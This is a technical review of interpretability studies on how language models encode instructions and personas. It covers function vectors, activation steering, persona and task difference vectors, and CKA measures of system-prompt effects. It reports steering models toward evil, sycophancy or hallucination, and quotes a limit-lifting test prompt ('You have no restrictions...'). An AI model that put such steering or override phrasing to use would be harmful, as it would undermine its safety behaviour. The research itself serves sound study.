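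Llama 7B behaved much as this predicts. In a task that turned lower-case letters into capitals and capitals into lower case, it scored 100% with examples but 55% with the task vector, because it found the right letter but chose the case almost at random. When the task went in only one direction, it scored at least 91% with the vector. Copying and antonyms, which resemble the two exceptions, worked well in both directions. For translation between English and French, accuracy fell from 54% with examples to 35% with the vector.

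A system prompt for an interpreter sets this kind of two-way task, since the model must answer English with French and French with English. Dong and colleagues derived the limit for vectors extracted from examples, so it may not apply to vectors extracted from instructions. They also put several vectors into prompts that still contained examples, but with four examples this raised Llama 13B's accuracy on two-way tasks only from 70% to 73%.

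Function vectors also pick up the form of the prompts they come from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, a 2026 study of function and concept vectors, vectors from French prompts pushed larger models towards French answers even when the task was to find antonyms. Vectors from multiple-choice prompts made an opening bracket more likely. Some of the difference between vectors from instructions and vectors from examples may therefore reflect the layout of the prompts. The method also doesn't work in every model. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), a function vector alone failed to make Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters perform a task.

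### A stress test for attention heads

A high causal score is easy to over-interpret. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) asked whether heads that look essential to a task actually carry it. Quirke tested three post-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on tasks such as arithmetic, comparing numbers and adding clock times.

One head in Qwen2.5 7B passed every preliminary test on clock times. It was the leading head in a set of five whose removal damaged the answers, a probe could read the task from these heads, and restoring its original output on the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. Quirke then copied the head's output from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying the output from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target,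 as a control, raised it by 1.34. The head had carried over something about the context, but not specifically "add". None of the representative heads that Quirke tested this way transferred its operation cleanly.

These results don't contradict the evidence for function vectors, which passed a separate transfer test. In the same study, a function vector raised Qwen's success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to do the opposite, success stayed at 0% with the vector.

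Hendel and colleagues had found that when they gave a model examples of one task and inserted the task vector of another, the model mostly did the second task. With examples of forming the past tense and a vector for the "-ing" form, it gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. One likely reason for the difference is that they replaced the state at the last token, which removed what the model had gathered there about the first task. Quirke added a vector to the state, so it had to compete with an explicit request that was still present.

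### From one line to a long system prompt

The experiments support the idea that a model can condense a short instruction into an internal state that affects later tokens. Bigoulaeva and colleagues' results are especially relevant to system prompts because the model forms its summary before it sees the question. In a chat, such a summary would be among the system prompt's stored states before the user writes anything. One of their tasks was to decide whether an animal can fly. The instruction gave the task in its first sentence and the answer format, "yes" or "no", in its second. More of the traced paths to the answer started at the first full stop than at the second. A model may therefore form several summaries at different positions in a prompt with many rules, instead of one at the end.

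*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an instruction fits into one vector. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small trained network weighted the layer 12 states of all the tokens in a prompt such as "Given a country, return its capital", and the weighted sum replaced the state of a placeholder token at layer 2. On eight kinds of task from the network's training, but with new wordings and questions, the model scored 85.4% with this vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither. On three new kinds of task, it scored 63.0% with the vector and 95.0% with the full instruction.

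In a preliminary test on a 1-billion-parameter model, one vector held nine kinds of task at once with no clear loss of accuracy, so a single vector may have room for more than one short instruction. But storing nine lookup tasks is much easier than applying thirty interdependent rules, and Ardoin and colleagues didn't show that their method works for long prompts or for reasoning.

System prompts also often set a tone or manner, which function vectors capture poorly. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) tested function vectors on Llama 2 7B Chat. They worked well for antonyms and capitals but badly for making toxic sentences harmless. When the task was to continue a negative sentence positively, they steered the model in the wrong direction. Even the 20 highest-scoring heads had little causal effect on these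 broader behaviours. Vectors built from differences in the whole residual stream did better, and researchers use a similar approach for personas.

Extending the method to a real system prompt would also require a suitable uninformative prompt. Random text can stand in for "Map a country to its capital city", but replacing several pages of rules with random text changes the role, tone and format all at once, and a head that scored highly could be responding to any of them. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes a way to find function-vector heads from a single run per prompt, without a replacement text. However, one function vector would still combine the effects of all the rules. To find which heads carry a particular rule, researchers would have to change only that rule.

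## Replacing a persona prompt with vectors

A function vector can replace a short instruction when the answer is a single word. A persona affects a whole reply, so replacing it with a vector is a harder test. Researchers delete the persona from the prompt, add a vector that should have the same effect, and compare the replies. Vectors can produce the general behaviour that a persona prompt specifies, but a single vector at a single position falls far short of the prompt's full effect.

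### Subtracting one prompt from another

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, supplied the basic method. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to answer in valid JSON. For each pair i, they took the residual-stream state at the last token with the instruction, hᵢ⁺, and without it, hᵢ, and averaged the differences:

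v = average over i of (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ)

Each request appears on both sides of the subtraction, so most of its content cancels and the effect of the instruction remains. They then rescaled v to length 1, which gives a direction u, and added c·u at one layer and every token position, with

c = z̄ − h·u

The product h·u measures how far the current state points along u, and z̄ is the average of h·u over prompts with the instruction. If z̄ is 12 and h·u is 5, then c is 7. If h·u is already 12, the method adds nothing. Every token therefore ends up with the same amount of u.

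The test used format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, and four models of up to 9 billion parameters. With neither the written instruction nor the vector, the models met the requirement by accident about 10% of the time. The vector alone raised this to about 30%, and the written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%. The vector worked well for instructions such as writing in lower case. It failed when the reply had to end with a particular sentence, because that sentence differed from prompt to prompt and the averaging removed it.

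Difference vectors also capture whatever an instruction mentions, even something the model is told to avoid. The vector for answering in Urdu raised the scores of tokens such as "Pakistan" and "Islam". The vector for "do not use this word" made the forbidden word more likely, so Stolfo and colleagues instead computed a vector for including the word and subtracted it.

### Persona and task terms

Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, applied the same subtraction to prompts such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings" to test whether the resulting state is just the effect of Yoda plus the effect of the haiku. The test uses four prompts, pairing each of two personas with each of two tasks. The table labels the state each prompt produces at a given layer and position.

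| Persona | Give advice on a difficult decision | Write a haiku |
|---|---|---|
| A thoughtful person | h₀ | hₜ |
| Yoda | hₚ | hₚₜ |

The persona term is the change from swapping only the persona, and the task term is the change from swapping only the task:

Δₚ = hₚ − h₀

Δₜ = hₜ − h₀

The interaction term I is whatever the two leave unexplained when both change at once:

I = (hₚₜ − h₀) − Δₚ − Δₜ

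By definition, hₚₜ = h₀ + Δₚ + Δₜ + I. The last term would include, for example, any adjustment needed to fit Yoda's word order into a haiku. Xu replaced the true state hₚₜ at one layer and position with h₀ + Δₚ + Δₜ, leaving out I, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

The measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares two sets of probabilities for the next token. If p(t) is the probability of token t in the unedited run and q(t) its probability in the edited run, then

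KL = Σₜ p(t) ln(p(t) / q(t)).

KL is zero when the two runs make identical predictions. If the unedited run gives two tokens 50% each and the edited run gives them 62.5% and 37.5%, KL is 0.032. Xu fed both runs the same ten tokens from the unedited reply and compared their predictions over those tokens.

The main model was Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and the prompts combined four personas with three tasks. The table gives the median KL.

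| Position of the edit | Layer 6 | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.0004 | 0.033 | 0.371 |
| First answer token | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.049 |
| Second answer token | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.060 |

At layer 10, the sum of the two terms did nearly as well as the true state. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters gave similar results in their early and middle layers. For Gemma, the median KL at layer 10 and the last prompt token rose to 0.072 with eight longer personas and six tasks. The approximation at that token was much worse in later layers, with a KL of 1.371 at layer 18 for the short personas.

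KL may be low because the sum is close to the true state, or because the state at that position matters little when later layers can attend again to the persona, which is still in the prompt. The second explanation would also account for why KL rises with depth, since an edit at a higher layer leaves fewer layers to compensate for it.

The directions of the vectors give some independent support to the first explanation. At the last prompt token in layer 14, the cosine between the true shift, hₚₜ − h₀, and the sum Δₚ + Δₜ was 0.874, where 1 would mean the same direction. That is a close match for vectors with thousands of coordinates, but the part of the true shift perpendicular to the sum is still 49% as long as the shift itself.

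### Deleting the persona text

Xu then removed the persona from the prompt, leaving "As a thoughtful person" and the task, and inserted the sum at the last prompt token at layer 14. The target was again the model's predictions under the full persona prompt. Over 24 combinations of long personas and tasks, inserting the sum lowered the median KL by only 7%, from 3.05 to 2.84.

The additive approximation was not the main problem. In an oracle test, Xu inserted the true state hₚₜ from the full persona prompt, which includes the interaction term, and KL fell only to 2.64, closing 13% of the gap. If these figures are averages per token, the tokens that the persona prompt favours were typically about 21 times less likely without the persona, 17 times with the sum inserted and 14 times with the true state.

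Inserting the sum at more layers didn't help either. KL was 2.81 with three layers and 3.01 with nine, the latter almost as high as with no vector. Xu suggests that fixing the state at many layers blocks the processing that normally happens between them.

These results look very different from those of Hendel and colleagues, who copied one state and recovered most of a model's accuracy on simple tasks. Those tasks had one-token answers, so the copied state had to influence only the next prediction, while Xu's vector had to influence ten. The model makes each prediction after the first from a new position, and the inserted state can affect it only if attention carries information there from the last prompt token.

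The written persona leaves much more for attention to read than Xu's edit, which changes the state at only one position. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the scale with Llama 3 70B. In that model, a token that follows 100 others can draw on 64,000 stored signals of 128 dimensions each, one for every combination of layer, head and position (80 × 8 × 100). A persona prompt of a few dozen tokens supplies a large number of these signals.

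### Why removing the persona term barely matters

KL divergence over ten tokens doesn't show whether a reply sounds like the persona, so Xu also counted words and phrases characteristic of each persona, such as "scalability" and "single point of failure" for the engineer and "symptoms" and "diagnosis" for the doctor. Xu chose these markers from the persona descriptions before running the experiment. Gemma then wrote 80 tokens for each of the 24 combinations of eight personas and three review tasks.

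| Condition | Replies with at least one marker |
|---|---|
| Full persona prompt | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Sum of persona and task terms put in place of the true state | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona term subtracted from the true state | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Task only, no persona text | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

Both edits were made at layer 14 on the last prompt token, with the persona text still in the prompt. Subtracting the persona term reduced the number of replies with persona markers by only one out of 24. The subtraction changes the state at that position but leaves the keys and values of the persona's own tokens in the cache. Layers above 14 can still attend to them from the same position, and every later token can attend to them at all layers. By the time the model writes "scalability" as its fortieth token, the engineer persona can have influenced it through many other routes. Deleting the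 persona text removes all these routes, and the markers almost disappear.

The subtraction result undermines Xu's claim that the 58.3% confirms that the additive state preserves the persona. Replies did slightly better when the edit removed the persona term altogether. Because the text is still present, the test is too insensitive to show what the state at that position contributes. The markers are also crude, since the teacher's list includes "for example" and "understand", which appear in many ordinary replies.

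A persona's influence may also be stored outside its own tokens, in the punctuation after it or in the tokens of the task. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), a study of edits to the key-value cache, found that models store conclusions about earlier text on delimiter tokens, such as punctuation, so overwriting only the stored states of the original words fails.

Xu's single-author study used single-turn English prompts on models with at most 3 billion parameters. It shows that one position isn't enough in these models, but doesn't identify which set of positions and layers would be.

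### Prompting as an edit at every token

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does at every position of the reply. They let a model write a reply under a steering prompt, such as one asking for sycophancy. They then ran the model over this same reply twice, once with the steering prompt and once without, and subtracted the states at each reply token i:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the prompt) − hᵢ(without the prompt)

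Adding Δᵢ to the activation of each token i in the second run exactly reproduces the first run's activations at that layer. In this sense, prompting is a form of activation steering that uses a separate vector for each token. Other researchers describe the same effect as a temporary change to the weights for each token. Constant steering adds one vector z at the same strength α to every token, so it matches the prompt's effect at that layer exactly only if Δᵢ = αz for every i.

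The measurements contradict that assumption. In Llama 3.2 3B, the length of Δᵢ varied greatly within a single reply. The prompt had a strong effect at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering, but almost none at many other tokens. Other models and traits showed the same unevenness. Stolfo and colleagues' method varies its strength, but only to give every token the same final amount of u, so it doesn't match the prompt's pattern either.

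The split of a head's output into a prompt part A and a part B from the rest, w·A + (1 − w)·B, explains why the effect should be uneven. Without the prompt, the output would be B, so the prompt's direct contribution is the difference:

w·A + (1 − w)·B − B = w(A − B)

The prompt's share of attention, w, changes with the current token. If w is 0.4 at the start of a sentence and 0.01 in the middle of a word, and A − B has the same length in both places, the prompt contributes 40 times as much at the start of the sentence. The model uses the same stored prompt at every step, but what it retrieves also changes with the token.

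Experiments also suggest that personas enter the residual stream through attention. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), the persona direction changed abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model) and stayed nearly constant afterwards. Intervening at that attention layer greatly strengthened the persona, while intervening on the MLP's output had little effect.

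### Learning the strength from the current token

Heyman and Vandeputte replaced the prompt with a simpler rule that keeps one direction z but computes a new strength for every token:

hᵢ → hᵢ + α · λ(hᵢ) · z

λ(h) = ReLU(g·h + b)

Here α sets the overall strength, and training finds the vectors z and g and the number b. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If b is −1, a token with g·h = 2.5 gets a strength of 1.5, and one with g·h = 0.4 gets none. The strength depends only on the state before steering, much as a head's attention to the prompt depends on a query computed from the current state.

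Some versions of the rule were trained to reproduce the activations that the prompt causes, and others only to make the prompted reply more likely. In the persona and format tests, the rule was trained on replies in which the prompt had worked, so it could in principle outperform the prompt. One variant edits a single layer, while another has a separate rule for every layer, each applied to the already steered output of the layer below.

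The traits in the persona test were evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. Stronger steering produces more of a trait but less coherent text, so Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods when their replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. The table gives average trait scores out of 100 for versions trained to reproduce activations.

| Model | Constant, one layer | Token-specific, one layer | Constant, all layers | Token-specific, all layers | Persona prompt |
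|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 66.8 | 95.8 | 92.5 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 74.7 | 91.3 | 96.4 | 95.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.8 | 60.9 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token clearly helped when the edit was in one layer. The common method of adding a plain difference vector at constant strength scored much worse, between 29 and 35. But when the edits were in all layers, constant steering did about as well as token-specific steering and sometimes beat the prompt. So although prompts steer some tokens more strongly than others, a method can produce the trait without copying that unevenness.

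The activations suggest why constant steering works despite this. Heyman and Vandeputte measured the distance between each method's activations and the prompt's, on a scale where no steering scores 1. Constant steering in one layer scored above 1 at that layer, so its activations were further from the prompt's than with no steering. In later layers the score fell below 1, as the model's processing moved the effect towards the tokens where a prompt would have produced it. From layer 10 onwards, the token-specific rule applied in all layers was closer to the prompt than a differently worded prompt for the same trait was.

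Two methods that matched the prompted model's activations about equally well learned quite different vectors at the same layers. Different combinations of edits can therefore produce nearly the same activations, so a close match doesn't mean the rule has recovered the prompt's mechanism.

### Where one direction is not enough

Results were less favourable for format instructions. The next table shows the percentage of IFEval format instructions that each model followed. Its constant and token-specific versions are the ones trained to make the prompted reply more likely, and its difference-vector column comes from rerunning Stolfo and colleagues' method.

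| Model | No instruction | Difference vector | Constant, one layer | Token-specific, one layer | Token-specific, all layers | Written instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 11.9 | 29.0 | 11.6 | 62.8 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6 | 39.1 | 10.7 | 54.9 | 68.7 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8 | 19.8 | 19.0 | 62.7 | 61.1 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4 | 30.8 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 71.9 | 85.7 |

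Setting the difference vector's strength separately for each token more than doubled its success in most cases, but the written instruction still worked much better in the strongest model. For several instruction types, training to reproduce the prompt's activations made almost no progress. In those cases, a single direction apparently can't capture what the prompt does, however well the rule chooses the strength.

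Part of the difficulty is that some instructions contain a detail that changes each time, such as the number of sections to write. A single vector for "use sections" can't also specify that there should be three. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out the five instruction types with such details, the all-layer rule beat the written instruction in three of the four models. A system prompt with names, dates and thresholds would have the same problem. According to the conference summary of *Steer Like the LLM*, the method targets single instructions, not full system prompts.

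A third benchmark, AxBench, tests how well a model can work one of 500 concepts into its answers, with scores from 0 to 2. The token-specific rule, applied in all layers, scored 0.87 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.12 on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting. In the smaller model, the gain came with a drop in relevance to the question, from 1.76 to 1.43.

Combining a vector with the written instruction usually worked better than the instruction alone. On IFEval, adding the single-layer token-specific rule to the prompt raised the success rate to 83–93%, though most models' replies became somewhat less coherent.

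Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer an account of how prompts and vectors combine. They treat the model as assigning a probability to a persona and updating it by Bayes' rule:

log odds after the prompt = log odds before the prompt + evidence from the prompt

In this account, examples of the persona's answers add evidence, and a steering vector shifts the starting odds. If the log odds start at −4, the persona has a probability of about 2%. Adding 2 raises this only to 12%, but adding another 4 raises it to 88%. A vector that has little effect by itself can therefore make the persona more likely than not when the prompt has already brought the model close to even odds.

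The account's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B on held-out data. But the prompts contained up to 128 worked examples instead of a written persona, and in the persona tests the model answered only yes or no. The result provides little evidence about how the strength of steering should vary over a long reply.

### Steering only a few tokens

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, show that a brief edit can do more than Xu's results suggest. They start from the mathematical question of whether changing one existing token can give an attention head the same output as an extra prompt token would.

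For a single query, it usually can. Let eₙ and eₚ be the exponentials of the scores of the existing token and the prompt token, and vₙ and vₚ their values. The two tokens together add eₙvₙ + eₚvₚ to the top of the attention fraction and eₙ + eₚ to the bottom. One token adds exactly the same amounts if the exponential of its score is eₙ + eₚ and its value is

(eₙvₙ + eₚvₚ) / (eₙ + eₚ).

A suitable vector can give the existing token this score and value if some change to the token's state alters the score without altering the value. For example, if eₙ = 1 and eₚ = 3, the new value must be one quarter of vₙ plus three quarters of vₚ.

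The match can fail on the next query, which gives different scores. If eₚ is now 0.25, the right mixture is 80% vₙ and 20% vₚ, but the edited token still has the old mixture. Zhu and Zhu prove that the match holds for some changes of query and that the error outside this set grows at most in proportion to the distance from it. In OLMo 3 7B, longer prompts generally produced larger errors, and steering more tokens with the same vector also increased them. A long system prompt should therefore be especially hard to replace this way.

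Adding vectors at only a few tokens worked well for changing behaviour, which is a less strict goal than matching a head's output. Zhu and Zhu added them at one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, and then let the model continue without further steering. They tested four models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a maths problem. These short edits often kept much of the effect of steering every token and reduced accuracy on other questions less. Prompting worked well for sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering did better on refusals and on plain-text answers, where the models' tendency to box answers made them less likely to follow the written instruction.

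These results are compatible with Xu's because the tests differ. Zhu and Zhu chose the strength that worked best and counted any reply with the right behaviour as a success, whereas Xu added the persona term at its natural size and compared exact predictions. Xu also fixed the ten reply tokens in advance, so the vector couldn't affect later predictions by changing the text. In an ordinary reply, once a steered model has written "Sorry", it is likely to go on to refuse even if nothing of the vector remains.

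That explanation works less well for the format of a final answer, which comes after a long stretch of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the edit creates a lasting internal state or acts through the words the model writes.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors specifically for this kind of brief edit, applying them only to the first two and last two tokens of the user's prompt. These edits also alter the tokens' stored keys and values, which the model can use throughout the reply, so the vectors work more like a written prompt than like constant steering. On AxBench, the vectors scored 1.10 in Qwen2.5 32B, ahead of prompting at 1.06 and vectors applied to every token at 0.98. In Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored higher, at 1.08 to the vectors' 0.91.

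Steering every token also sharply reduced accuracy. On a short test of school arithmetic, Qwen2.5 32B solved 97% of the problems without steering, 93% with a steering prompt, 79% with four steered tokens and 7% with every token steered. The prompts in this test were about 1,000 tokens long. Steering four tokens produced the intended concepts less reliably than a written prompt did, with steering scores of 1.08 against 1.47 in Qwen2.5 32B and 0.39 against 1.03 in Gemma 2 2B.

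## How far different instructions change a model's layers

A constant steering vector shifts every state by the same amount in the same direction. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how much of an ordinary instruction's effect is a uniform shift of this kind. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that personas change far more layers than safety instructions do. They conclude that a model registers a safety prompt without deeply acting on it. Their evidence is too weak to support this, largely because their measure ignores uniform shifts, and safety prompts seem to work partly through such shifts.

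### The same texts under two questions

Cheng and Kriegeskorte gave models the same set of texts or images twice, each time with a different question. One set had 1,920 short stories, each pairing one of eight emotions with one of eight topics. The questions for this set were "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". Five other sets varied features such as writing style, artistic style and the number of people in a photo. The text models were OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, and the image models were BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B.

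For every story, the researchers recorded the residual-stream state at the last token of the input, just before the answer begins. At each layer, these states form two clouds of points, A for the first question and B for the second, with one point per story in each. The squared distance between the clouds, relative to the size of cloud A, was at most about 0.01 in the early layers. It grew with depth and reached between 0.1 and 1 at the top.

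In the upper layers, the points for stories with the same emotion also formed tighter and better separated clusters under the emotion question than under the topic question. The other datasets showed the same pattern on average.

### Five kinds of map

Cheng and Kriegeskorte then looked for a single rule, or map, that takes every point in cloud A to its partner in cloud B. They tried five kinds of map, each including the simpler ones as special cases.

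A two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Suppose four stories sit at the corners of a rectangle under the topic question. The horizontal coordinate is 3 for a career story and −3 for a family story, and the vertical coordinate is 1 for joy and −1 for sadness.

| Map | Formula | What can happen to the rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | It slides to another place. |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | b + c(x − a)Q | It also turns or flips, and grows or shrinks evenly. |
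| Rotation with axis scaling | b + (x − a)QD | After turning, it also stretches by different amounts horizontally and vertically. |
| Affine | b + (x − a)M | It can also lean over into a parallelogram, because each new coordinate can mix the old ones. |
| Nonlinear | b + g(x − a) | Its straight sides can also bend. |

Here x is a state in cloud A. In the first row, b is the difference between the centres of the two clouds. In the other rows, a is the centre of cloud A and b is the centre of cloud B. The number c sets the overall size, Q is a rotation or reflection, and D holds one scaling factor per axis. M is any matrix, and g is a small neural network.

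In the original rectangle, the joyful career story and the sad one are 2 apart, while the two joyful stories are 6 apart, so the stories group by topic. Sliding or turning the rectangle doesn't change these distances. Uniform scaling multiplies both by the same number, so the stories still group by topic.

Scaling the axes can change how the stories group. If the map shrinks the horizontal axis to a third and triples the vertical axis, the career stories end up 6 apart and the joyful stories 2 apart, so the stories group by emotion. This works only if the direction that needs stretching lies along an axis after the rotation, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte reused the rotation they had fitted for the previous map. An affine map can stretch the points along any direction, including a diagonal.

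### The share each map explains

The researchers fitted each map to four fifths of the items and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every item had been in the test part. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distance from mapped A to B) / (squared distance from A to B).

Suppose the squared distance starts at 100, falls to 40 after the best translation, and falls to 32 when the best rotation and uniform scaling are added. Then translation explains 60% of the change, and rotation and scaling explain another 8%.

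Translation explained the largest share. It dominated in the early layers and remained substantial in all later ones. The step to affine maps added the second-largest share, and rotation with uniform scaling added the third-largest. Axis scaling and the nonlinear map added the least. On average, the order was the same in all six groups of question pairs, including those in which the first question was unrelated to the material, such as "What is the capital of France?". The network for the nonlinear map had only one hidden layer of 512 units, so a larger one might explain more.

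Individual models departed from this average. OPT-2.7B, the only text model without instruction tuning, relied less on translation and more on the complex maps in its early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the two newer models use a more compact code for the instruction. This explanation is a guess, since the three models also differ in size, age and training data.

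### Answering the other question

A map can fit the states well and still miss the part that affects the answer. To check for this, Cheng and Kriegeskorte ran the model on a new item with question A, replaced the last token's state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model continue. For comparison, they also inserted the real state from question B.

One test gave LLaVA-OneVision photographs, with "What is 2+2?" as question A and "How many people are in this image?" as question B. Without an edit, the model answered "4". With a translation at layer 22, it answered "two" for six of the seven photographs in the published sample, although the real state from question B gave answers from zero to ten. With rotation and uniform scaling, the answers varied with the photograph. For example, the model answered "zero" for a photograph without people and "five" for one with five people.

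The map contains no information about any particular photograph, so either the count was already in the state or the later layers retrieved it from the image in response to the edited state. When question A was "Are there people in this image?", translation alone gave the right count for several photographs, perhaps because the state already held more information about the people in them.

Across the models and datasets, translation alone moved many answers towards question B, and each richer map brought them closer. The affine map was the first that nearly reproduced the grouping of the points under question B. Translation and rotation with uniform scaling can't change which points are closest together, as in the rectangle. Axis scaling helped somewhat, but the affine map helped much more, apparently because the features that question B brings out don't line up with single axes. The nonlinear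 map did best, but its lead over the affine map was smaller than the affine map's lead over axis scaling.

An affine map is also far more flexible than a translation. With 4,096 coordinates, as in Llama 3 8B, a translation has 4,096 adjustable numbers and M has nearly 17 million. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 items. Testing on new items guards against memorisation, but the new items came from the same dataset. When the researchers applied Llama 3's story maps to a dataset of writing styles, translation explained much less in the deeper layers. Maps fitted in the other direction transferred better. Rewording the emotion question made little difference in Llama 3 except in the earliest layers.

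*Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* seems to offer contrary evidence. In that study, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) put relevant questions, irrelevant questions or random words in front of texts and trained probes to read labels such as sentiment or topic from BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The added text changed the probes' accuracy, but relevant questions didn't consistently help more than irrelevant ones. This may be entirely because the models are small, older and not instruction-tuned. The measures also differ. In the rectangle, a probe can read the emotion perfectly before and after the axes are rescaled, so an instruction can make a feature much more prominent without making it easier for a probe to read.

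Cheng and Kriegeskorte used single questions, edited one token at one layer and didn't include system prompts with standing rules. Their results describe how an instruction changes the states from which a model starts its answer, but don't show whether a persona and a safety rule change a model to the same extent.

### Comparing layers with CKA

Usama and Chang made that comparison with 17 instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 general queries with each of 20 system prompts and without one, and compared the states of the query's tokens at every layer. Each point in their analysis is one token within a query, whereas each point in Cheng and Kriegeskorte's is the last token of a whole story or photograph.

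Their measure was centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for comparing neural networks. The first step, centring, subtracts the average state from every token's state. The next step takes the dot product of each pair of tokens i and j, which gives a table of similarities. If K is the table with the system prompt and L the table without it, then

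CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where the sums run over all pairs. A value of 1 means that the two tables have the same pattern, and lower values mean that the tokens relate to one another differently.

CKA between the rectangle and any translated, rotated or uniformly scaled copy is exactly 1. Centring removes the translation, rotation leaves all dot products unchanged, and the division in CKA cancels the scaling. Scaling the axes unequally, so that the stories regroup by emotion, lowers CKA to 0.22.

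Kornblith and colleagues wanted CKA to ignore rotations because two networks trained from different random starting points can represent the same things along different axes. Usama and Chang used it to compare a model with itself under different instructions. The model's later layers respond to fixed directions, so a prompt that shifts or rotates the states can change the output completely while CKA stays at 1.

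They call a layer changed if its CKA, averaged over the 100 queries, is below 0.95. A prompt's penetration depth is the share of layers that it changes:

penetration = (layers with average CKA below 0.95) / (all layers).

Despite its name, penetration measures the share of layers a prompt changes, not their depth. A prompt that changes 8 of 32 layers has a penetration of 25%, whether those layers are the first 8 or the last 8.

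### Personas, formats, domains and safety rules

The 20 system prompts came in five categories of four. The table gives the average penetration in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Penetration |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
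| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Persona and format prompts changed significantly more layers than safety and minimal prompts, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The gap was just as clear in the largest models. In Llama 3.1 70B, personas changed 81.5% of the layers and safety prompts changed 9.1%. In Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average (15.0 tokens against 13.8 for personas).

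The categories overlap. The Shakespearean actor, the persona with the highest penetration (61.2%), had to answer in iambic pentameter, and the Python programmer (54.5%) could write only code, so both prompts also set a format. The grumpy old man had no explicit format but still reached 47.8%, and the kindergarten teacher reached 36.2%. The physics professor and the other domain prompts are also personas in the ordinary sense, but they ask for expertise without a special manner of speaking. Penetration seems to depend mainly on how much the reply has to differ from the model's usual style, which is also how Usama and Chang explain the order of the personas.

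That explanation makes the low figure for safety prompts less surprising. The 100 queries covered facts, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. On these, a model that obeys a rule against helping with violence or hacking should answer much as it would without the rule, while a model told to play a grumpy old man has to sound grumpy in every reply. The experiment therefore compared instructions that applied to nearly every query with ones that rarely applied.

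The averages for the last two categories also need care. One of the four safety prompts was the opposite of a safety rule: "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." One of the minimal prompts was an empty string. If the empty prompt changed no layers, the other three averaged 6.5%, even closer to the average for the safety prompts.

### Differences between model families

The models differed almost as much as the prompts. This table gives each model's overall penetration.

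| Family | Penetration by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 3.6% (1.5B), 13.9% (3B), 17.9% (7B), 18.8% (14B), 19.4% (32B), 20.1% (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 35.7% (3B), 59.4% (8B, Nemotron Nano), 64.2% (70B) |
| Gemma 2 | 46.2% (2B), 45.2% (9B) |
| Gemma 1 | 33.3% (2B) |
| OLMo 2 | 68.8% (7B) |
| Mistral | 50.0% (7B) |
| Phi-3.5 | 37.5% (3.8B) |
| InternLM 2.5 | 31.2% (7B) |
| SmolLM2 | 4.2% (1.7B) |

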